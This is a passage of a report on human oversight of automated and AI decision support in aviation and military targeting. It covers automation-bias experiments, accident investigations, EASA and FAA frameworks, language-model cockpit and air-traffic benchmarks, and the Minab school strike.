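That figure is probably too high. The paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched to match it. It describes the analysis as a test of disagreements, but the 516 cadet rounds nearly match the total number of easy rounds in which cadets received an algorithm's advice, which works out to about 519. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer when the algorithm confirmed it would then count as having rejected good advice.

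"Black Box Warfare", whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system. It found strong evidence of aversion to algorithmic advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This is the most realistic of the military experiments, and it counts against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever the computer recommends.

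The study doesn't rule out over-reliance in war, where a unit may be under pressure to produce targets and the participants' colleagues may already be accepting most of them. An officer who refuses a strike that would kill many civilians may be objecting to the deaths rather than to the algorithm. In the study, explanations reduced aversion to the algorithm, but that is an improvement only if the advice people then accepted was sound.

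Asking officers about their trust in AI is a poor substitute for testing whether they accept wrong advice from it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust. This is useful to anyone introducing a system, but trust doesn't always predict behavior, since Skitka's students distrusted their aid and still followed it.

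Advice can also sway people on moral questions, where they can't check the answer against an instrument. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 cadets (48 percent) changed their answer. The share was almost the same for both kinds of adviser. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

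Since the dilemma had no right answer, these changes weren't errors. Some cadets may have found the arguments persuasive, and others may have felt they were expected to respond to the advice. But a commander who relies on a system's advice about acceptable civilian harm should know that opposite advice might have swayed them just as easily.

Specific training can reduce commission errors, though not by enough to rely on. Skitka's second experiment compared three kinds of instruction. Students told they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and those told they must verify them followed 3.31. Students taught about both commission and omission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59, which was still 43 percent of the wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference, and none of the training reduced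 omission errors.

Experience may help more when people see the consequences of their decisions. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes how British air traffic controllers work safely with tools that aren't fully dependable. They learn where each tool tends to fail by using it daily and swapping stories with colleagues, and they develop workarounds. A controller who wrongly trusts a tool will often find out within minutes, as the aircraft move, but targeting officers often lack that feedback.

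### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

A language model can justify its advice in clear prose, which could in principle help a reader find the flaw. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that these models may instead make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Two experiments tested this on members of the public.

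In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 US adults difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave 125 high school graduates science and mathematics problems from a demanding Indian entrance exam. In both experiments, half of the AI's answers were wrong. The table shows how often participants accepted correct and wrong answers. The shares for wrong answers in the second experiment were calculated from its published accuracy figures.

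| Experiment | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67 | 78 |
| | Explanation | 78 | 83 |
| | Sources | 73 | 68 |
| | Explanation and sources | 80 | 77 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 61 | 53 |
| | Summary of the model's reasoning | 65 | 52 |
| | Full reasoning | 76 | 55 |
| | Argument for the answer | 75 | 58 |
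| | Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 |

Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People often accepted wrong answers even without an explanation, because the team had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Links to sources instead lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points, although people clicked on a link in only about a quarter of cases. Participants also relied less on explanations that contradicted themselves. One such explanation contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

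Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", but in their data full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. It raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. Giving arguments for and against was the only format that clearly raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. However, each group had just 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so a difference of 6 points could easily be chance.

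Fluent explanations therefore raise reliance on wrong answers, but the increases in these experiments were modest, and reliance on right answers rose more. The harm would be greater with a system that was usually wrong about the hardest cases. Adding more text isn't a reliable remedy. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, found that showing people a language model's analysis of every factor behind a recommendation didn't significantly improve their decisions. A version that adapted the analysis did help people rely on the AI more appropriately.

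Explanations are more useful to experts when they point to something the expert can judge. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched AI agents manage a simulated sector while the display showed which aircraft each agent considered relevant. One agent was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one. The controllers saw that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing", and concluded that the agent was too cautious. A confident paragraph about safe separation might have hidden that mistake. The sessions were an early evaluation and did not measure how often controllers caught errors.

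There is even less evidence on pilots who use language models. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes a cockpit adviser that professional pilots tried in a flight simulator, and *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes another that eight pilots used during simulated preflight tasks. The first study evaluated whether the advice was relevant, and the second evaluated whether the system kept the pilots' workload manageable. A system can do well on both measures and still mislead a pilot on the one occasion when it is wrong. To measure that risk, researchers would have to plant wrong advice, as Mosier and Skitka did with the engine fire.

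### The Patriot shootdowns

Two accidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq look like commission errors with real weapons. On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The battery also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply.

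Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its investigation in 2004. It found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide. Much of their communications equipment hadn't arrived, so they couldn't easily compare their display with the wider air picture. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and included little about false alarms.

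On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. The cascade began with an error in an automated aid, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it worse.

Following wrong advice doesn't prove that the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado were biased. They had little independent evidence, and the lack of an identification reply from the aircraft seemed to confirm what the software showed. A sceptical crew might also have fired, because a real missile could have killed them while they waited. The British investigators thought that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

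The case is better evidence of over-reliance by an organisation than by individuals. The army had decided how much its crews should trust the system long before the crews saw the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that when procedures require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with senior leaders rather than with an operator's automation bias.

### The USS Vincennes

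On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, traced part of the mistake to an early report of a military code, which had probably come from another aircraft at the airport. The investigators believed that stress and the expectation of an attack then led to what they called "scenario fulfillment", in which operators fit new information to the threat they already had in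 mind.

The displays made the mistake easier to make because the large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude. Operators had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether the plane was climbing.

Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. According to the investigation, Aegis held accurate data but did not identify the plane to them as civilian, so the crew had no such finding to reject. They misread or misreported the data, which makes the case weak evidence that people distrust algorithms.

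It is also the reverse of automation bias, because the crew would probably have held fire if they had relied on the recorded altitude. They needed someone to read the altitude again and a screen that clearly showed the plane was climbing. Training them to be more suspicious of the computer wouldn't have helped.

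## How has aviation kept people in charge of automated systems?

Civil aviation has fixed many faults like the unclear displays on the Vincennes because investigators publish detailed accounts of serious accidents, which regulators and manufacturers use to change equipment, training and procedures. Three of these investigations each exposed a different weakness in how people and automation shared control.

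### Three accidents

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and gives the pilots a spoken command to climb or descend if a collision is close. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

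The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS commanded them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the DHL crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided just over half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

Germany's accident investigation bureau found that the controller had been covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and that maintenance work had disabled a visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. It also found that the published instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS for avoiding a collision. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, changed its procedures so that pilots follow a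 TCAS command even if a controller contradicts it.

Crews need to know in advance which instruction takes priority, because they won't have time to work it out. In this case the rule gives TCAS priority because it coordinated both aircraft, whereas the controller couldn't see what it had commanded. Software that recommends a target or a route seldom has such a clear advantage over the people it advises, so the same rule wouldn't suit it.

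The pilots of Air France 447 struggled to take over from the automation. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of the Airbus A330 as it flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. The captain was on a rest break, so two surprised co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, without reliable airspeed readings.

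One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but according to France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the crew never recognised the stall. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The speed readings had recovered within about a minute, and other crews had survived similar failures. But the BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The stall warning was also misleading. At very low measured speeds the software treated its data as invalid and silenced the warning, so lowering the nose, which was the right response, could set it off again. If people must take over from automation in the hardest cases, they need practice at doing so and a clear indication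 of what has failed.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia with 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training. Indonesia's investigators concluded that this made it harder for crews to respond, and criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react to the fault.

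A crew can hardly oversee a function that nobody has told them about, but they can sometimes stop it. The day before the crash, different pilots had the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using and landed safely, without knowing that MCAS existed.

Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots how to switch the motor off before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian crew switched it off, but they were flying too fast to move the tail surface far enough with the manual wheel. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Investigators disagreed about how much the crew's handling, such as leaving the engines at take-off power, contributed to the crash.

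Disclosure was necessary, but the crew also needed an override that worked in the conditions they faced. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once each time the nose rises too far. The FAA also required pilots to train on it in a simulator. In 2020 the US Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose such functions to the regulator.

### What pilots forget

Air France 447 also raised the question of whether airline pilots were losing the ability to fly without automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 flight hours, mostly in automated aircraft.

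The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and aborted landings with different amounts of automation. A second pilot in the cockpit did tasks on request but, by design, offered no advice. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else.

The 16 pilots' hand-flying was slightly rusty but mostly sound. During arrivals, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 2 percent of cases with the autopilot on and 10 percent with it off, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two of them said they ever practised with all the automation off, yet the skills they had once learned thoroughly seem to have lasted.

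Keeping track of the flight was harder. When the pilots had to navigate with older radio equipment instead of the flight computer, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. The pilots could still operate the equipment, but most of the serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where the plane was and decide what to do next.

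Casner and colleagues also disabled the automatic fault warnings and introduced three instrument failures. The table gives the percentage of pilots in each category.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100 | 69 | 81 | 75 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 94 | 63 | 56 | 38 left their assigned heading |
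| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100 | 94 | 94 | 94 triggered the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each problem, but they often didn't respond correctly. All five who didn't check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude. During the airspeed failure, which resembled the one on Air France 447, half of the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular airline training did no better.

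Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that watching the automation closely maintains these skills. But the study can't establish that, because easily distracted pilots might do badly for other reasons. It also had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so although it shows which skills were weak, it can't show how much automation had weakened them.

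A larger study, reported by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hörmann in 2016, was less encouraging about hand-flying. It tested 126 airline pilots as they flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice seemed to matter more than total experience. This study also compared different groups of pilots at one time rather than following the same pilots as their skills changed.

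The results suggest that staff who are expected to take over when software fails should practise the whole decision. A planner who can still draw a route by hand may have lost the habit of checking whether the aircraft is where the route assumes it is.

### Europe's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's aviation regulator, grades AI by how much it does without a person. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels. The table adds an invented flight-planning example for each.

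| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses data, with no link to a decision | Has no direct interaction with it | Software sorts old flight records |
| 1: assistance | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Decides | Software ranks routes and a planner picks one |
| 2: human-AI teaming | Makes decisions or acts automatically | Oversees it and can step in | Software reroutes flights while a planner supervises |
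| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | May be remote or absent | Software reroutes flights with nobody watching |

Most decision support in military planning would fall under Level 1, where the person needs to understand the output well enough to judge it. At Level 2 the person's job changes from deciding to supervising, so they also need alerts and a way to override the system. EASA (2024) divides this level into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the AI helps with a person's own goal under an agreed division of tasks. In collaboration, they pursue a shared goal and can adjust who does what. EASA considers that the AI's greater authority at Level 2 calls for specific design principles for the interaction. At Level 3 there may be nobody to step in, so much more depends on the design and on monitoring after the system enters service.

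The levels describe formal authority, so they can miss the drift that occurs when a planner accepts every Level 1 recommendation. EASA partly makes up for this by proposing questions for regulators to ask, including whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For Air France 447, the answer would have been no. The paper also recognises that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

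Another of its proposals could create a bad incentive. EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification, meaning proof that it is fit for its purpose, if people fully and independently verify its output. Otherwise, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. This is sensible in principle, but a company could save money by claiming that its staff verify everything, and experiments on automation bias show that people often fail to check a machine's output even when they can. A regulator should ask for evidence that the checks find planted errors before accepting them as a substitute for testing the tool.

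Most of this framework is still a proposal. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a set of draft specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the EU AI Act. EASA wants a framework that could later extend to areas of aviation the Act doesn't cover. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the consultation was due to close in February 2026, and lists Boeing, Amazon and the FAA among the members of the group that helped develop the draft.

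The draft is generic, and a second proposal is needed to add it to the rules for each part of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026, but EASA's September 2026 conference paper didn't list it among recent publications. In June, however, EASA released new draft technical guidance that covers Level 3 and additional techniques such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. It took comments on the guidance until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

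Manufacturers don't have to wait for all this to finish. EASA already applies its earlier guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for features that existing rules don't cover. According to Dubois in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, the first AI systems approved might be alerts for pilots at risk of running off the end of a runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. Both would warn a pilot rather than take over the flight.

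### The American approach

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA proposes to work through existing certification processes where possible, start with lower-risk uses and build on experience. The roadmap's main technical distinction is between systems that finish learning before they enter service and systems that keep learning in use. Engineers can test the first kind and approve each new version, but a system that keeps learning might come to behave differently from the one they tested.

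The roadmap also advises against describing AI as if it were a person. The FAA wants people to treat it as a tool, so that responsibility stays with those who design and use it. EASA instead uses the term "human-AI teaming". It doesn't hold software responsible either, but the word "team" could encourage a pilot to expect a colleague's judgement from the software. However, EASA's levels require a developer to specify how much authority the software has, which calling it a tool doesn't do.

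In September 2026 the FAA launched an $875 million programme that uses AI to make American airspace more efficient, though critics object that it won't solve the larger problems of air traffic control (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*). The company Air Space Intelligence is building software for the overhaul, and its chief executive has been answering public concerns about it (Rose, 2026, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*).

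Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, has promised that AI will enter the system gradually and remain under human oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, was sceptical about introducing an AI tool at airports around Washington, but a conversation with the head of the FAA eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). A promise of oversight is hard to judge without details of what controllers see, how long they have to respond and what happens when they reject the software's advice. EASA suggests that regulators ask about these same details.

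### Flying with fewer pilots

In an airline crew, a second trained person watches the same flight, a check that most users of decision support lack. Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Single-pilot operations would go further and have only one pilot for the whole flight.

Pilots already spend short periods alone. Under current European guidance, one pilot can nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The manufacturers propose extending the time alone to two hours or more. They argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that better systems and new procedures could make up for the missing pilot.

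Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed the idea for EASA using earlier research, interviews, a large survey and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it would be as safe as flying with two pilots awake. Their main concerns were these:

- A pilot can fall ill or become confused. In one simulation study, a colleague took about 90 seconds on average to notice. Sensors aren't yet as reliable, especially when the pilot is only partly incapacitated. A colleague can also ask a question and judge the answer.
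- A sleeping pilot may need up to 35 minutes after waking to think clearly, according to earlier research. The simulator tests did not find that this grogginess harmed performance, but they had few participants. Crews did have trouble working together again after an emergency woke one of them.
- A lone pilot has to check their own work. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace a second pilot's cross-checks in all situations.

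They also raised the more ordinary problem of toilet breaks. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, but the simulated solo periods lasted two and a half hours. A pilot who couldn't wait might have to leave the controls to a colleague who was still half asleep.

Rutten and colleagues didn't prove that removing the second pilot is unsafe. They couldn't estimate how well some planned systems would work because manufacturers hadn't given them details. But regulators require new operations to be at least as safe as existing ones, so the burden of proof is on the people who propose the change.

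EASA paused its work on single-pilot airline operations until new research and cockpit technology are available, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). The agency described single-pilot airliners as "not foreseeable in the next decade" in a statement quoted in AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. Airbus accepted that flying would need "a well-rested and competent human pilot in command" for the foreseeable future. That wording refers to only one pilot, which leaves room for a later attempt at single-pilot operations. Advanced automation projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly may stay in research for some years, as Dubois reports in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*.

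Pilots' unions welcomed the findings. The European Cockpit Association called them a "reality check" and warned that the motives for cutting crews remain. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, considered its safety concerns vindicated, according to its *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The unions' interest in protecting jobs, like manufacturers' interest in selling aircraft, doesn't make the unions' objections wrong. Rutten and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions about safety.

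A second person isn't automatically a good check, as Skitka's research with pairs of students showed. Airlines get more from two pilots by giving them different jobs. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, while the pilot monitoring watches the instruments, calls out deviations and handles other systems. This division gives each pilot a defined duty to catch the other's mistakes.

### Language models as flight assistants

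Researchers are now testing language models in some of these supporting jobs. What such an assistant can do depends partly on the code that controls when the model is called and which tools it can use. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this code the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. A dispatch assistant with access only to weather reports can't change a flight plan, however badly it misunderstands a request, but it could if developers connected it to the filing system.

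Work on dispatch has mostly involved planning, as with FRAMe, or answering questions. ChatATC's developers trained it on more than 80,000 records of past programmes for delaying flights on the ground, and deliberately limited it to strategic questions that aren't critical to safety. In *Pre-Flight*, Brooker and Hughes (2026) built a test of 300 multiple-choice questions on regulations, airport ground operations and similar topics. They present it as a precondition for using language models in work that isn't critical to safety, such as writing documentation or training material. It tests knowledge, so a good score wouldn't show that a model could manage a disrupted flight. Under US airline rules, the dispatcher and the captain are jointly responsible for planning a flight, and using an assistant to draft the plan doesn't relieve either of them of that responsibility.

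Cockpit assistants advise the crew during a flight or help them prepare for it. *LeRAAT* combines live flight data and weather with passages from the aircraft's manuals to recommend what to do in an emergency. *AdaptiveCoPilot* changes its visual, spoken and written cues according to how hard the pilot's brain is working. In a virtual cockpit, pilots finished preflight tasks faster with it than with a paper checklist, though too few pilots took part for a firm conclusion. With both systems, the pilot still operates the aircraft.

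*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models more authority and tested how well they could carry out emergency procedures. In a simulated cockpit, each of 12 models acted as the pilot monitoring, who could read instruments and set switches while an imagined colleague flew the plane. The 73 tasks came from the handbooks of two light aircraft and included engine failures, fires and electrical faults. To succeed, a model had to complete every required step without breaking a safety rule. Breaking a rule counted as a failure even if the model later corrected the mistake.

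The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6 percent of its runs. It broke a safety rule in only about 3 percent, so most of its failures were incomplete procedures. In two thirds of the failed runs across all 12 models, the model achieved the most important results, such as restarting an engine, but left other steps undone.

Each model attempted every task three times. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded all three times on 39 of the 73 tasks, or 53 percent. If its failures had been spread evenly and at random, it would have done so on about 38 percent (0.726 × 0.726 × 0.726). Its failures were instead concentrated in certain tasks, so an airline could bar an assistant from the procedures it handles badly. But models also skipped steps in one run that they had completed in another, and a pilot who had seen a procedure go well twice might not watch closely the third time.

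Models gave persuasive reasons for some of their mistakes. In one electrical-fire task, a model left the standby battery off while restoring power because switching it off had been part of the fire procedure. In another, a model read an active fire warning and decided it was probably left over from a fire that was already out. Several models gave similar reasons for departing from the handbooks, apparently because general flying knowledge conflicted with the rules for that aircraft. On the tasks where this happened most, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded only 40 percent of the time.

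The models had to work from memory, without the handbook's emergency procedures or a checklist. An assistant that retrieves such material, as *LeRAAT* does, should make fewer errors of this kind. The test also had no human pilots for comparison. It is better evidence about which mistakes to expect than about whether a crew with an assistant would be safer.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in the role of air traffic controller. The researchers transcribed the radio exchanges from a real light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay and had each model answer the pilot's 36 transmissions one at a time. Another model, GPT-5.5, graded a sample of the answers from 1 to 5.

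The models averaged about 4.1 for handling call signs and for brevity, but only 2.1 for giving the right instruction. GPT-5.4, the best overall, scored 2.86 for correctness. A human expert who regraded 180 answers gave scores roughly a point higher but also ranked correctness lowest. The expert could see the first set of grades, so the two sets weren't independent. Even so, the pattern is worrying because controllers and pilots may take fluent radio language as a sign of competence.

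The models performed worse when given more detailed instructions. With the longest set, they often answered "Roger" when the pilot needed a clearance. Each empty reply stayed in the conversation and made another more likely. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controller's, the models recovered much of the lost performance. An assistant that drafts messages for a controller to correct would get a similar benefit, as long as the controller corrects them.

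The models had no radar or live traffic data, so they often lacked the information needed to choose the right instruction. Giving them that data might help a great deal, and an earlier group has let a language model resolve conflicts between simulated aircraft by itself. But Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that current models should stay outside the control loop. They suggest using them to draft routine transmissions, run training simulators or screen recorded conversations.

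Screening is probably the easiest of these to introduce safely. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) tests models that combine transcribed radio calls with weather, flight tracks and charts to identify hazards at airports where pilots coordinate by radio without a controller. Ghazanfari and colleagues report that the models scored above 0.85 in telling normal situations from dangerous ones, where 1 means no missed dangers and no false alarms. A safety analyst could use the models to choose which recordings to review first. If they missed a dangerous one, the analyst might lose a chance to learn from it, but no pilot would be relying on the result.

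## What has human review amounted to in AI-assisted targeting?

Armed forces publish much less about their strikes than aviation investigators do about accidents, so most of what outsiders know about human review in AI-assisted targeting comes from unnamed officials, leaked findings and groups that count deaths remotely. Journalists have looked most closely at a missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. US forces had used the Maven Smart System to plan their attacks.

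### What the Maven Smart System does

Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that Google was the first technology partner for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme, but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and the American software company Palantir took over. The project now has two parts. Computer vision models search images and video for vehicles, people and other objects. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, combines their output with radar, satellite data, written reports and other feeds in a single display.

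The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that in the planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. The AI tools also helped evaluate the results after a strike. Maven therefore gathers and analyses information and makes a first selection, while people approve the targets and other forces attack them.

Accounts differ on how close the language model inside Maven comes to choosing targets. Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in the New York Times in March, in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, that Anthropic's Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly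 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Both may describe the same work, because a ranked list of points of interest is very close to a list of suggested targets. By March the Trump administration was replacing Claude with rival models, after Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

US forces didn't necessarily strike every target the AI suggested, and the Pentagon hasn't said how many of the suggestions commanders approved. By 11 March, US forces had hit 5,500 targets, an average of more than 450 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the war as head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

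### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, in a building that had once been part of the base. Satellite images reviewed by the New York Times show that a fence went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. The Washington Post dates the dividing wall to 2015 and found a play area on Google Earth images from 2017. The school also had a website, as Reuters reported in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

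According to Barnes and colleagues, data from the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the school as military when officers at CENTCOM received it and used it to create the coordinates for the strike. The DIA keeps a numbered database of possible targets, and a particular agency or command is responsible for keeping each entry up to date. Sources disagree about what kind of site the school was thought to be. One person told The Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

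The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, says at least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

Staff later checked the school's entry and renewed it. According to a letter to the defence secretary, published by Senator Kaine's office, the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The Decoder also reports that the building went through several reviews without anyone updating the record.

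Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the Minab base would have been a deliberate target, meaning one selected in advance. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a closer examination with computer vision. The commander who approves a US target is usually a three-star general or admiral, but the public still doesn't know who approved this strike.

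The first bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and teachers in Minab began calling parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was hit at about 10:45. One father told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was still waiting outside when a missile struck.

Counts of the dead vary. In March, Iranian officials said that at least 175 people had died, most of them children. By July, Iranian state media were reporting 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* instead gives the state media's total as 168. It also reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and put the full toll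 between 157 and 168. Amnesty International counted 156, including more than 120 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

### How the explanations changed

The first explanation was ordinary human error. In March, people briefed on a preliminary US inquiry told the New York Times that American forces had hit the school because of outdated data. Investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, but officials thought this unlikely. A former senior defence official made a similar point to The Washington Post, saying that the United States had been preparing target lists for Iran for decades and that it would be surprising if the site wasn't already on one.

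Officials gave this account less than two weeks after the strike and said they didn't know why nobody had double-checked the data. Human Rights Watch (2026) objected to the idea of a "blameless mistake", because the law requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians.

In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had known much of the intelligence was old. Three sources said the commanders bypassed warnings in the databases and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the platform that staff used to develop targets.

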